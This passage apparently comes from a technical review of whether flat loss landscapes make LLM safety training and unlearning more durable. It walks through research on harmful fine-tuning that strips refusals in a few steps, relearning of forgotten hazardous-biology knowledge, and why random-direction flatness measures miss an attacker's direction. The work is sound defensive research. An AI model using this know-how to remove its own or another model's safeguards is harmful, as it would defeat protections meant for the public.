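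Adaptive sharpness doesn't perturb weights that equal zero. A new LoRA adapter multiplies two small matrices, one of which normally starts at zero. That matrix stays at zero, so perturbing the other doesn't change their product. Adaptive sharpness over such an adapter's weights is therefore exactly zero for every model, however fragile its refusals are.

Researchers first proposed adaptive sharpness to predict how well a model generalises to new data. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it in modern image and text models and found that it correlated poorly with generalisation and better with training settings such as the learning rate. These settings could also confound a study of durability, because defences differ in their learning rates.

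### What random directions miss

Landscape plots are the most familiar way to show flatness. The researcher draws two random directions, δ₁ and δ₂, and plots

L(θ + αδ₁ + βδ₂)

over a grid of α and β. A grid of 21 by 21 points needs 441 evaluations of the loss. The VISAGE score reduces random-direction measurements like these to a single number.

Springer and colleagues derive that moving n weights a distance r in a random direction from a minimum of the loss raises the loss on average by about r² × trace/(2n). For the concentrated loss, a random move of length 1 raises it by about 0.0000007, while a move of the same length along a sharp direction raises it by 50, about 70 million times as much. If the model breaks when the loss has risen by 2, an attacker who knows a sharp direction has to move the weights a distance of 0.2, compared with about 1,700 in a random direction.

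Now suppose a defence reduces the curvature in each of the 100 sharp directions from 100 to 1 and adds a curvature of about 0.0000014 to every other direction, which brings the trace back to 10,000. We call the result the spread-out loss.

| Measure | Concentrated loss | Spread-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Trace | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Worst rise at distance 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
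| Average rise at distance 0.1 in random directions | 0.000000007 | 0.000000007 |

The smallest weight change that breaks the model is now ten times as large, but plots of the two losses along random directions would look the same. Sampling more directions would not help, because almost all of them overlap equally little with the sharp ones.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found this difference between random and worst-case directions in real models. Along random directions, safety and other abilities stayed almost constant over a wide range and then collapsed. When they used gradients to search for the most damaging direction of the same length, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. They also report, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score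 unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This result is useful for assessing rounding errors and other random damage, but it doesn't help much against attackers because they never pick a direction at random.

Chen and colleagues also plotted performance along the direction in which ten steps of harmful fine-tuning had moved the weights. Safety collapsed quickly along it, while general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up. The worst direction for all abilities together therefore differs somewhat from the attacker's direction, because the attacker wants a model that still works.

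### Curvature along the attacker's direction

If the attacker's direction is known, we can measure curvature along it. For a direction u of length 1, the curvature is uᵀHu, which takes one Hessian-vector product or three forward passes:

[L(θ + εu) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − εu)] / ε².

Granziol and Juarev prove that this second formula gives a weighted average of the curvature between θ − εu and θ + εu, with the most weight at θ. A larger ε therefore smooths out small ripples in the loss, which may help when the attacker's steps are also large.

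The safety loss may also have a slope along the attacker's direction, so curvature alone doesn't determine how much an attack changes it. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) adds the slope and curvature terms to estimate how an update for another objective changes a safety loss. The estimate's error grows with the cube of the step's length, and the paper warns against using the formula to predict how far refusals will fall in a large collapse, which is what a successful attack causes.

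Critical sharpness, which Kalra and colleagues presented in early 2026, replaces the formula with a direct test. Take the update Δθ that the optimizer would make and find the smallest learning rate η_c at which a single step would raise the loss:

η_c = the smallest η > 0 with L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ), and λ_c = 2/η_c.

For a quadratic loss with one weight and curvature a, η_c is 2/a, so λ_c equals a. For a quadratic loss with many weights, λ_c is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. It equals the largest eigenvalue only if the gradient lies entirely along the sharpest direction.

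To find η_c, a program doubles or halves a trial learning rate until one value lowers the loss and another raises it. It then repeatedly halves the gap between them. Given the update direction and a reasonable first guess, this takes five or six forward passes. Kalra and colleagues used this method on the published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Critical sharpness fell early in pretraining and then rose for the rest of training. Smaller experiments had shown the same rise in the largest eigenvalue, but nobody had shown it at this scale.

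Relative critical sharpness uses two losses. The update direction comes from loss 2, and the test is whether loss 1 goes up:

η_c(1→2) = the smallest η > 0 with L₁(θ − ηΔθ₂) > L₁(θ).

Kalra and colleagues took loss 1 to be the loss on general web text, or on another task, and computed the update from a mixture of web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other tasks. The curves for the different tasks crossed at about 70% web text, so that mixture should allow the largest learning rate before any task suffers. When they trained the model, the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge came at about 60% web text. Measuring relative sharpness at the starting weights therefore helped predict what further training would damage, although the experiment tested forgetting rather than safety.

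For harmful fine-tuning, loss 1 would be the safety loss and loss 2 the attacker's loss. This measure is the most relevant one here because it measures how the safety loss responds to the step an attacker would take. It also includes the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient, which the largest eigenvalue leaves out.

As defined, though, this measure fails for a direct attack. If the attacker's first step raises the refusal loss however small the step is, η_c is zero and the sharpness is infinite. The same happens if the model is exactly at a minimum of its refusal loss, because any move along a curved direction raises the loss. The search would halve the learning rate until it reached its limit of 40 tries, and most models would get the same meaningless score.

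A natural fix is to measure the smallest step that raises the safety loss by a set amount, such as 2, because this distance depends on the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. If the safety loss has slope b and curvature c along the attacker's direction, the distance α solves bα + ½cα² = 2. With no slope, reducing c from 4 to 1 doubles the distance from 1 to 2, as in the one-weight bowl. When b = 2, the same reduction in c increases the distance only from 0.62 to 0.83.

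Finding the update direction can take more computation than measuring the sharpness along it. Kalra and colleagues didn't have OLMo's optimizer state, so they accumulated Adam's running averages over 100 batches without changing the weights, then averaged their results over another 100. An attack at a high learning rate broke the undefended Llama in about 40 steps, so running the attack would have taken less computation for anyone who only wanted to know how many steps the model would last. Measuring sharpness is more useful for explaining why one model withstands an attack longer than another, or for comparing many models when a single gradient is enough to set the direction.

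The other difficulty is that an attack takes many steps and keeps changing direction. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a local approximation of the loss stays accurate during training. They trained a 150-million-weight language model, replaced its loss with a quadratic approximation at various checkpoints, and continued training on the approximation. From checkpoints in the last fifth of training, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another 5% to 10% of the training budget. From the halfway point, it stayed that accurate for at most 2% of the budget. This is encouraging for released models, which have finished training. But the experiment kept the same kind of data and tracked the loss being minimised, whereas an attacker changes the data and minimises a loss other than the safety loss.

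### Which loss, prompts and weights?

The refusal loss can be either a token-level loss, which is the negative log-probability of a refusal text, or the share of answers that a judge rates as harmful. Only the token-level loss has a useful Hessian. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the share rated harmful is a step function, with zero slope almost everywhere and sudden jumps in between. For example, if the probability of refusing falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the token-level loss rises from 0.05 to 0.60, but the model still refuses and the judge's rating stays the same. At 0.45 the model complies, and the rating changes to harmful.

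Chen and colleagues found that the same model's landscape has a flat-bottomed basin when they plot judged answers but is smooth and curved when they plot likelihood. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also plots judged attack success, so the width of its basin does not measure curvature. The judged rate is closer to what matters to the public, and the noise-averaged measure still works on it because averaging over random weight changes smooths out the steps in the rate.

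A different problem with the token-level loss is that it can look flat just because the model is confident. If refusing and complying are the only two options, and z is the difference between their scores before conversion to probabilities, then the curvature of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the curvature falls 90-fold, but the distance in z to the point where the model complies only triples, from 2.2 to 6.9. The 1/√h rule for a quadratic bowl would predict a more than ninefold increase in that distance.

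*When Safety Routing Breaks* is one of the few studies to measure the sharpness of a refusal loss directly, and this effect complicates its main result. For each module of the network, it computes the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 more refusals lowered these eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. But in the two-option example, the empirical Fisher is proportional to (1 − p)², so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower it a hundredfold while only doubling the distance to compliance. The 100 test prompts also came from the set used for the extra safety training, on which the model should be especially confident.

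After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model with extra safety training complied with 60% of harmful requests, compared with 75% for the original. This improvement is modest for a hundredfold drop in measured sharpness, which fits the reading that the drop partly reflects the model's confidence. But confidence can't explain everything, because the same fine-tuning raised measured sharpness elevenfold in one part of the last layer and lowered it further in the middle layers.

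In unlearning, the forget loss may have no minimum. If the method keeps raising the prediction error on dangerous text, the forget loss can fall without limit, and its slope is not zero at the released weights. Even when training settles, it does so where the slopes of the forget loss and the loss on retained material cancel, so neither slope needs to be zero. For small changes to the weights, the slope can then affect the forget loss more than the curvature does. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) therefore tries to reduce both slope and curvature, so that unlearning survives when users round the weights to save memory.

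Three methods flatten the attacker's loss. *SAUL* (2026) looks for the small weight change that most reduces prediction error on the forgotten text, and trains the model so that the error stays high even after that change. *Antibody* (2026) and Nguyen and colleagues' BECON both define flatness on the loss for harmful answers. These results shouldn't count as evidence about the safety loss unless it is exactly the negative of the attacker's loss.

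The measured sharpness also depends on the choice of prompts. Springer and colleagues computed their Fisher matrix on safe answers from a public dataset, while *When Safety Routing Breaks* used explicit refusals of harmful requests. Both describe the result as the geometry of safety, but a direction that changes how a model words a harmless answer may have little to do with whether it refuses. Averaging over prompts can also hide slopes that cancel each other. A model could be at the minimum of its average refusal loss while one update direction lowers the loss on fraud prompts and raises it on weapons prompts. An attacker interested only in weapons could use that direction to raise the weapons loss from the first step.

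Finally, sharpness should be measured over the weights the attacker will change. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* estimates curvature only for LoRA weights, which takes less compute but leaves out most of the directions available when training the whole model. Measuring one module at a time misses interactions between modules. If two weights in different modules each have a curvature of 1 and an interaction of 0.9, moving them together gives a curvature of 1.9, while measuring them separately gives only 1. Granziol and Juarev found that ignoring interactions between blocks can produce errors as large as the quantity being estimated, even in mid-sized language models.

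### What happens when training optimizes a proxy

Because the full measures are expensive, some methods train against a simpler formula that stands in for sharpness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined one for classifiers:

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²),

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, h its input and p the predicted probabilities. The formula is a valid upper bound on a particular measure of last-layer curvature. Other researchers had used it to certify how far an input could change without much harm, and as a term in the training loss.

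The certificate fails because it omits the slope. In Opazo's counterexample, the data contain the same input three times, twice with one label and once with the other. The classifier's average loss is lowest when it assigns these labels probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. The slopes for the three examples then average to zero, although none of them is zero. Reducing the input by 1% raises the loss on a majority-label example more than 210 times as much as the certificate allows. The same cancellation could occur between the weapons and fraud prompts above.

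Training on the proxy goes wrong for a different reason. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can make the proxy arbitrarily large. Opazo took 45 trained models and made a shifted copy of each with identical predictions and a proxy 100 times larger. After one training step that included the proxy, every model's predictions differed from its copy's. For five image classifiers, the largest gap in predicted probability was at least 0.99. Subtracting the average row from W before computing the proxy removed the discrepancy, but adjusting the proxy's weight in the training loss could not remove it in general.

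Opazo's models were small classifiers and none involved safety training, but a language model's output layer usually has the same freedom. A defence that minimised this proxy could lower it partly by shrinking the component shared by the layer's rows, which has no effect on refusals. In image classifiers that Opazo trained without any shift, that component inflated the proxy by only 10% to 12% at the start, and weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks the weights, then reduced the excess towards zero. A large drop in the proxy would therefore need another explanation, but the safety loss would not necessarily be flatter. In Opazo's small arithmetic models, the proxy was more than 100 times the curvature it was supposed to bound, even after the correction, so training could reduce the proxy a great deal without changing that curvature.

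## Do models with a wider safety basin keep refusing for longer?

There is only weak evidence that models with a wider safety basin keep refusing for longer. In 2024, one team scored four models on how well their refusals survived random weight changes, then fine-tuned two of them on harmful data. The model with the higher score ended up slightly safer, but both complied with most harmful requests. Later measurements suggest the difference was small because random weight changes barely test the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights.

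### How random weight changes revealed a basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They drew a random direction in weight space and rescaled it so that, in every layer, it was as long as the layer's weights. Moving a distance α = 0.1 along it therefore changes each layer by a tenth of its size. At regular steps along this line, they gave the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase.

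Peng and colleagues mapped the safety of four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama2, Llama3, Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.5. All four kept refusing when their weights changed slightly, then abruptly stopped as the changes grew. The tolerance for small changes surprised the researchers. Because a handful of harmful examples can break a model's safety, they had thought it might sit at a sharp point, where any change to the weights does damage.

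The edge of the basin is partly the point where the model stops writing coherent text. At α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, Llama2 produced gibberish, which counts as harmful because it contains no refusal phrase. The failures closer to α = 0 were real safety failures. At α = −0.25, the model fluently began a guide to creating and spreading viruses, though it still refused the same request at α = 0.25.

Peng and colleagues reduced each map to a number, the VISAGE score:

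VISAGE = average of 100 − A(α), for α drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5,

where A(α) is the percentage of harmful answers at α. They averaged over three random directions, because a test with eight directions on Llama2 gave almost the same result.

A model can have a high VISAGE score even if its basin is narrow. The formula includes only points where A(α) is below 100. Read literally, it gives a score of 100 to a model that refuses everything out to a distance of 0.4 and nothing beyond, and the same score to a model whose basin ends at 0.1. If the points outside the basin counted as zero, the scores would be 80 and 20. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

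### Two models under attack

Before any fine-tuning, the four models complied with between 0.2% and 2.5% of AdvBench's 520 requests. VISAGE separated them more clearly, ranking Llama3 first, then Llama2, Mistral and Vicuna. A score that could distinguish between models that look equally safe before an attack would be useful to developers.

Peng and colleagues tested this on only two of the models, Llama2 and Vicuna. They trained all the weights for five epochs (passes through the data) on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples.

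| Harmful training examples | Llama2 (VISAGE 85.3) | Vicuna (VISAGE 73.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

*Share of 520 AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse.*

Llama2 was safer each time, by 4.0, 3.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Vicuna had started 2.3 points behind, so that initial difference could account for more than half of the largest gap. Peng and colleagues did not calculate a correlation, which would have been uninformative because any two models with different basin scores and different outcomes give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

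The attacks were also too strong to distinguish the models well. Even the weakest attack broke both models, and the published scores don't show which broke first because they were taken at the end of training. Measuring how many steps each model took to break would have required a weaker attack and a check every few steps.

The two models are well suited to a comparison because they share an architecture and a pretraining run, since Vicuna-7B-v1.5 is a fine-tuned version of the pretrained Llama2. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training the same base model, which is similar to a developer's choice between two defences. It doesn't show whether VISAGE can rank models built on different base models, such as a Llama and a Mistral.

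VISAGE also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The older Mistral-v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default prompt and 20.8 with none, although its weights were the same. Mistral-v0.2 scored higher than Vicuna with default prompts (82.0 to 77.4) but lower without a system prompt (64.9 to 73.6). An attacker can use any system prompt, so a ranking that holds for only one is not much help. The paper also gives two scores for Vicuna, 73.3 and 77.4, without explaining why they differ. The difference is a third of the gap between the two models in the fine-tuning test.

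Another experiment by Peng and colleagues shows how much the training data matter. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples alone broke the models' safety, but when the researchers mixed in 100 safe examples, both models stayed below 2% harmful. The models started from the same weights in both cases, and so from the same basin.

Later papers adopted the safety basin more readily than they tested its link to durability. *AsFT* (2025) formally defined it as the set of weight changes along two random directions, up to a chosen distance, that keep harmfulness below a threshold. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* used VISAGE to compare ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B with three methods meant to preserve or restore safety.

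| Method | VISAGE | Harmful answers before any weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 21.1 | 24.7% |
| Vaccine | 28.8 | 19.3% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 3.4% |
| The paper's own method | 56.1 | 1.5% |

The two columns rank the methods in the same order, partly because the score includes the unchanged model and its near neighbours. The paper tested robustness with random weight changes and with prompts that force the first words of an answer, but not with further harmful fine-tuning. These four models could have provided a comparison of defences on one base model, but the paper doesn't report how many steps of harmful fine-tuning it takes before each one stops refusing.

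### Why random directions reveal little about an attack

Chen and colleagues found wide basins along random directions but a sudden collapse along the most damaging one. They call the landscape along random directions "most-case", because most directions look alike, and the one along the most damaging direction "worst-case".

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most-case safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general knowledge. It was much narrower in a Mistral model of similar size, so Chen and colleagues suggest that Mistral may lose its safety more easily. They ran their safety fine-tuning experiments only on Qwen, so they did not test whether basin width predicts durability across model families.

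They also found that basins grow with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B barely had one, while the 32B version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B version's. They concluded that larger models resist fine-tuning better. Hossain and colleagues did not see this pattern when they attacked the newer Qwen3 family, where the 8B model gave more harmful answers after the attack than the smallest model did.

The distances Chen and colleagues measured show that a basin defined by random noise tests little. For Qwen2.5-7B, they define the basin as the region reached by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight. Across seven billion weights, this noise moves the model a total distance of about 251.

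| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Harmful fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |

Ten steps of harmful fine-tuning taught the model to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", and its safety collapsed. Yet the harmful run in the table moved the weights only about 1/3,500 of the basin's radius. Even if each weight had moved by the full learning rate at all ten steps, always in the same direction, the distance would have been about 0.8, or 1/300 of the radius.

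A random move of length 251 is spread over seven billion directions, so it typically goes only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. The attack goes 0.071 along its own direction, about 24 times further. The random maps would therefore still show a wide, flat basin even if refusals collapsed at a distance of 0.05 in the attack's direction.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that a basin nevertheless gives some protection against every attack, whatever its data or optimizer. Imagine a cloud of noisy copies around the released weights and another around the fine-tuned weights. If the two centres are close together compared with the width of the noise, the clouds contain mostly the same copies, so their average safety must be similar. The guarantee is weakest when all the unsafe copies lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. In that case,

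average safety after fine-tuning ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

where p is the average safety of the noisy copies before fine-tuning, d is the distance the attacker moves the weights, σ is the noise added to each weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Qwen2.5-7B stays at least 90% safe (p ≥ 0.9) under noise of σ = 0.003 per weight. The guaranteed safety falls to 50% at a distance of 0.0038 and to about 2% at 0.01, the distance Chen and colleagues list as the limit of the guaranteed region. At 0.071, where the harmful run ended, the guarantee is practically zero. To guarantee 50% safety there, the model would have to stay 90% safe under noise of about 0.055 per weight, but noise of 0.006 reduced its coding score to zero.

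The bound also applies to the average over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model. An attacker has no reason to add noise, so the bound doesn't limit what an attacker can do with released weights. It could still matter to a company that controls how customers use their fine-tuned models and can add noise to the weights itself.

### The same basin under harmless and harmful training

Chen and colleagues also mapped the safety of Qwen2.5-7B along the directions in which several kinds of training move its weights. Safety held up about as well in the direction of the official long-context version as in random directions. The basin was narrower in the direction of one epoch of training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and safety collapsed fastest in the direction of ten training steps on AdvBench.

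They then compared two sets of programming examples, one with hidden security flaws and one without. Other researchers had found that training on the flawed code makes a model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The safety basin was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code, while general knowledge lasted equally well in both directions.

All these tests started from the same released model. They show that some training data weaken its refusals more than others, but not whether a model with a wider random basin would keep refusing for longer.

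### Training for a wider basin

Chen and colleagues designed the GO optimizer to enlarge the basin. At each training step, it adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. They used it to pretrain a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca. Its loss on the pretraining text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while the loss of a model trained with the standard optimizer, AdamW, rose from 2.94 to 3.49. The noise reduced forgetting, measured by this rise in loss, by about a quarter, from 0.55 to 0.40.

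A shorter experiment compared six training methods, including SAM at two radii and dropout at two strengths. This form of dropout multiplies the model's internal activity by random noise. The table gives the loss on pretraining text after the largest noise and after fine-tuning on three kinds of data. All six models started with a loss between 3.05 and 3.23.

| Pretraining method | Noise | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
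|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| SAM, radius 1.0 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Dropout, strength 0.1 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Dropout, strength 0.4 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

Chen and colleagues' figures don't support the strict correspondence they see between resistance to noise and resistance to fine-tuning. GO did best on both, but the model trained with weak dropout resisted noise much better than the AdamW model, yet forgot far more after every kind of fine-tuning. Their figures give a rank correlation between resistance to noise and resistance to fine-tuning of 0.6 for web text and about 0.5 for mathematics and code. With only six models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

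The experiment also undermines their argument that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models in the table had moved only a hundredth as far as the noisy ones, but for AdamW, all three kinds of fine-tuning did more damage than the noise.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to correlating flatness with durability across several models, but it compares training methods within one architecture and measures how well a small model retains ordinary text, not whether it refuses. The GO model also learned the Alpaca data about as fast as the AdamW model did. That is good for ordinary users, but if the same held for harmful data, the attacker's loss would fall about as fast despite the wider basin.

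### A flatter refusal loss and the same short attack

*When Safety Routing Breaks* addresses the question more directly because it measured the sharpness of the refusal loss before fine-tuning. As the previous section described, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 more refusals cut this sharpness about a hundredfold and reduced the share of harmful answers after a short fine-tuning run on Alpaca. Results on another harmless dataset and another model make that reduction look less reliable.

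| Model and fine-tuning data | No extra safety training | 256 more refusals | 10,000 more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

*Harmful answers after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.*

After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and answers, the much flatter Llama did only 2.4 points better than the original. The same extra training made Qwen do slightly worse after fine-tuning on Alpaca and better after fine-tuning on Dolly, though the reported sharpness figures are for Llama.

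The models with 256 extra refusals did worse than the originals in all four tests, even though they had started at 0% harmful and the originals at 6% to 7%. A better starting score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing for longer.

These tests compare versions of one model with different amounts of safety training, which is the best-controlled comparison available. Each run lasted only 25 steps, and the published scores are from the end of the run, so they measure how the model behaves after a fixed attack rather than how many steps it takes to break its safety training. The change in sharpness was measured for only one pair of models, so the tests cannot establish a trend either.

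### Curvature in the direction of reversion

Random noise may fail as a predictor because it tests the wrong directions. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, measured curvature along the path that undoes fine-tuning. It used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a narrow kind of text, mixed with varying amounts of its original pretraining data. They call the share of narrow text the concentration. Then, in the reversion phase, they trained on pretraining data alone and watched the model lose what it had just learned. At each step, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into the slope and curvature terms introduced earlier, g·δ and ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is that step's weight change, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the narrow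 text.

The first-order term, g·δ, is positive when the step goes directly against what the model learned in fine-tuning. The second-order term comes from curvature and can raise the loss even when g·δ is zero.

The second-order term became more important as the concentration rose, and the curvature along the reversion step increased steadily. Training on pretraining data can therefore erase a fine-tuned behaviour even when the two gradients don't conflict. This fits Springer and colleagues' explanation for their quartic law, in which harmless training drifts into directions where the safety loss is sharp.

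Splitting each step's rise in loss into first-order and second-order terms can make curvature look less important than it is. If the model starts at the bottom of a bowl with curvature c and takes ten equal steps of length s in one direction, the loss rises by 50cs². The second-order terms contribute ½cs² per step, or only 5cs² of that total. The other 45cs² counts as first-order because the model is on a slope after the first step, but that slope exists only because of the curvature.

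Researchers already knew that mixing in pretraining data makes fine-tuned behaviour more durable. Models fine-tuned with less of this data, and so with less durable behaviour, also had a sharper loss in the direction of reversion, as the sharpness hypothesis predicts for versions of a single model. But the proportion of pretraining data may also have changed how far fine-tuning moved the weights or how well the model learned the narrow text, and either could affect durability. Pythia-70M is also about a hundredth the size of the models in the refusal experiments.

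*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also measured sharpness along the path of training. It used the complete weight change from each fine-tuning run to make a second-order estimate of the resulting loss on pretraining data. The estimate was usually too high, so it worked as a rough upper limit. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was low and much too high when the learning rate was high.

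If refusals behaved the same way, the error would be on the cautious side, since a developer would expect the model to stop refusing sooner than it did. But the calculation requires the weight change that fine-tuning produced, so a developer would have to simulate the attack to obtain it before release.

### Would a change in the landscape's shape give a warning?

A developer might also hope to detect lost safety by checking whether fine-tuning has changed the loss landscape. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* compared a Llama-3-8B model before and after harmless fine-tuning. The landscape differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. The paper concludes that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safe behaviour largely intact.

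To get these figures, they plotted the loss over a 20-by-20 grid, using two directions based on gradients. At each grid point, they estimated the sum of the curvatures along the two directions. They then correlated the results before and after fine-tuning and defined the difference as

(1 − |correlation|) × 100%.

A difference of 1.46% therefore means a correlation of 0.985, and 20.37% means 0.796. The preprint of the same paper repeats the test with LoRA and reports differences of 12.79% for harmful content and 71.98% for general instructions. The difference was smaller for harmful content in both tests, but its size depended heavily on the fine-tuning method.

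Correlation does not depend on scale, so if fine-tuning made the landscape ten times sharper at every point, the correlation would still be 1 and the difference 0%. The 1.46% figure therefore does not show that sharpness stayed the same. *When Safety Routing Breaks* measured the size of the curvature instead and found that it rose elevenfold in part of the last layer, as the previous section mentioned.

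The landscape shows ordinary prediction error on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, rather than a refusal loss. The paper's repair method raises this error to make the model safer, so the error is closer to the loss an attacker would minimize. Because HEx-PHI consists of requests, the error may mostly reflect how well the model predicts the wording of a harmful request, which could stay the same while the model stops refusing.

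The shape would have given little warning in this case. After LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4% to 25.5%, yet the losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.995. A developer who relied on that correlation would have missed the damage, which a few hundred harmful requests revealed directly.

A preserved landscape may instead suggest that refusals are easy to restore. The paper's repair method reduced harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one recovered 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. But if ten examples can restore refusals, a similarly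 small amount of training may remove them again.

The landscape comparison covers one model before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot show which of two released models would keep refusing for longer. It also needs the fine-tuned weights, which an attacker would keep private.

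## Do unlearned models with a flatter forget loss relearn more slowly?

In the first experiments on this question, unlearned models that had been trained toward flat regions of the loss relearned more slowly, sometimes much more slowly. In an independent retest on a different model, the same kind of training added between zero and 17 steps to relearning once the attacker's learning rate was high enough to succeed. Neither team quantified sharpness, so the results show the effects of these training methods but not whether flatness caused them.

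### Five ways to smooth a forget loss

Fan and colleagues used NPO to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B-beta. They tested each model on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They defined unlearning effectiveness as the share of questions the model gets wrong, so guessing among the four options scores about 0.75.

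They trained one model with NPO alone and five more with a smoothing method added:

- SAM updates the model with the gradient from approximately the worst weights within a distance ρ.
- Random smoothing averages the forget loss over random weight changes, three at a time in these experiments.
- The gradient penalty adds the steepness of the forget loss to the training loss.
- The curvature penalty adds the amount by which the gradient changes over a short step uphill.
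- Weight averaging takes the mean of several late checkpoints, here every fifth step from step 100 of 125. Fan and colleagues' formula applies it to checkpoints from SAM training, so it may not be a separate method.

They then fine-tuned each model on 20, 40 or 60 passages of the forgotten text for one epoch, or on 20 passages for two or three epochs. Each score is an average over five random draws of passages.

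| Method | No attack | 20 passages | 40 passages | 60 passages | 20 passages, 2 epochs | 20 passages, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Random smoothing | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
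| Weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

*Unlearning effectiveness before and after relearning. Higher means more forgotten.*

Every smoothing method beat plain NPO in every attack, and SAM came first or tied for first each time. SAM's advantage was largest when the attacker had little text. Plain NPO ended at 0.37 whether the attacker trained on 60 passages once or on 20 passages three times, which is the same number of examples. The SAM model ended at 0.59 with the 20 repeated passages but at 0.45 with the 60 passages. SAM therefore provides much less resistance to an attacker who can find 60 passages than the last column suggests.

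Adding SAM to NPO reduced general ability only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 42% with SAM and 44% without it. Models that Fan and colleagues unlearned with RMU scored 57%.

Something besides the slope of the forget loss at the final weights probably helped the SAM model. To a first approximation, SAM and the gradient penalty both penalise this slope, so they should protect about equally well if a gentle slope explained all of SAM's benefit. Yet the gradient-penalty model scored 0.43 after three epochs, against 0.59 for SAM, even though Fan and colleagues tried penalty weights from 1 to 10 and SAM's ρ was only 0.01.

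### SAM with other unlearning methods and other text

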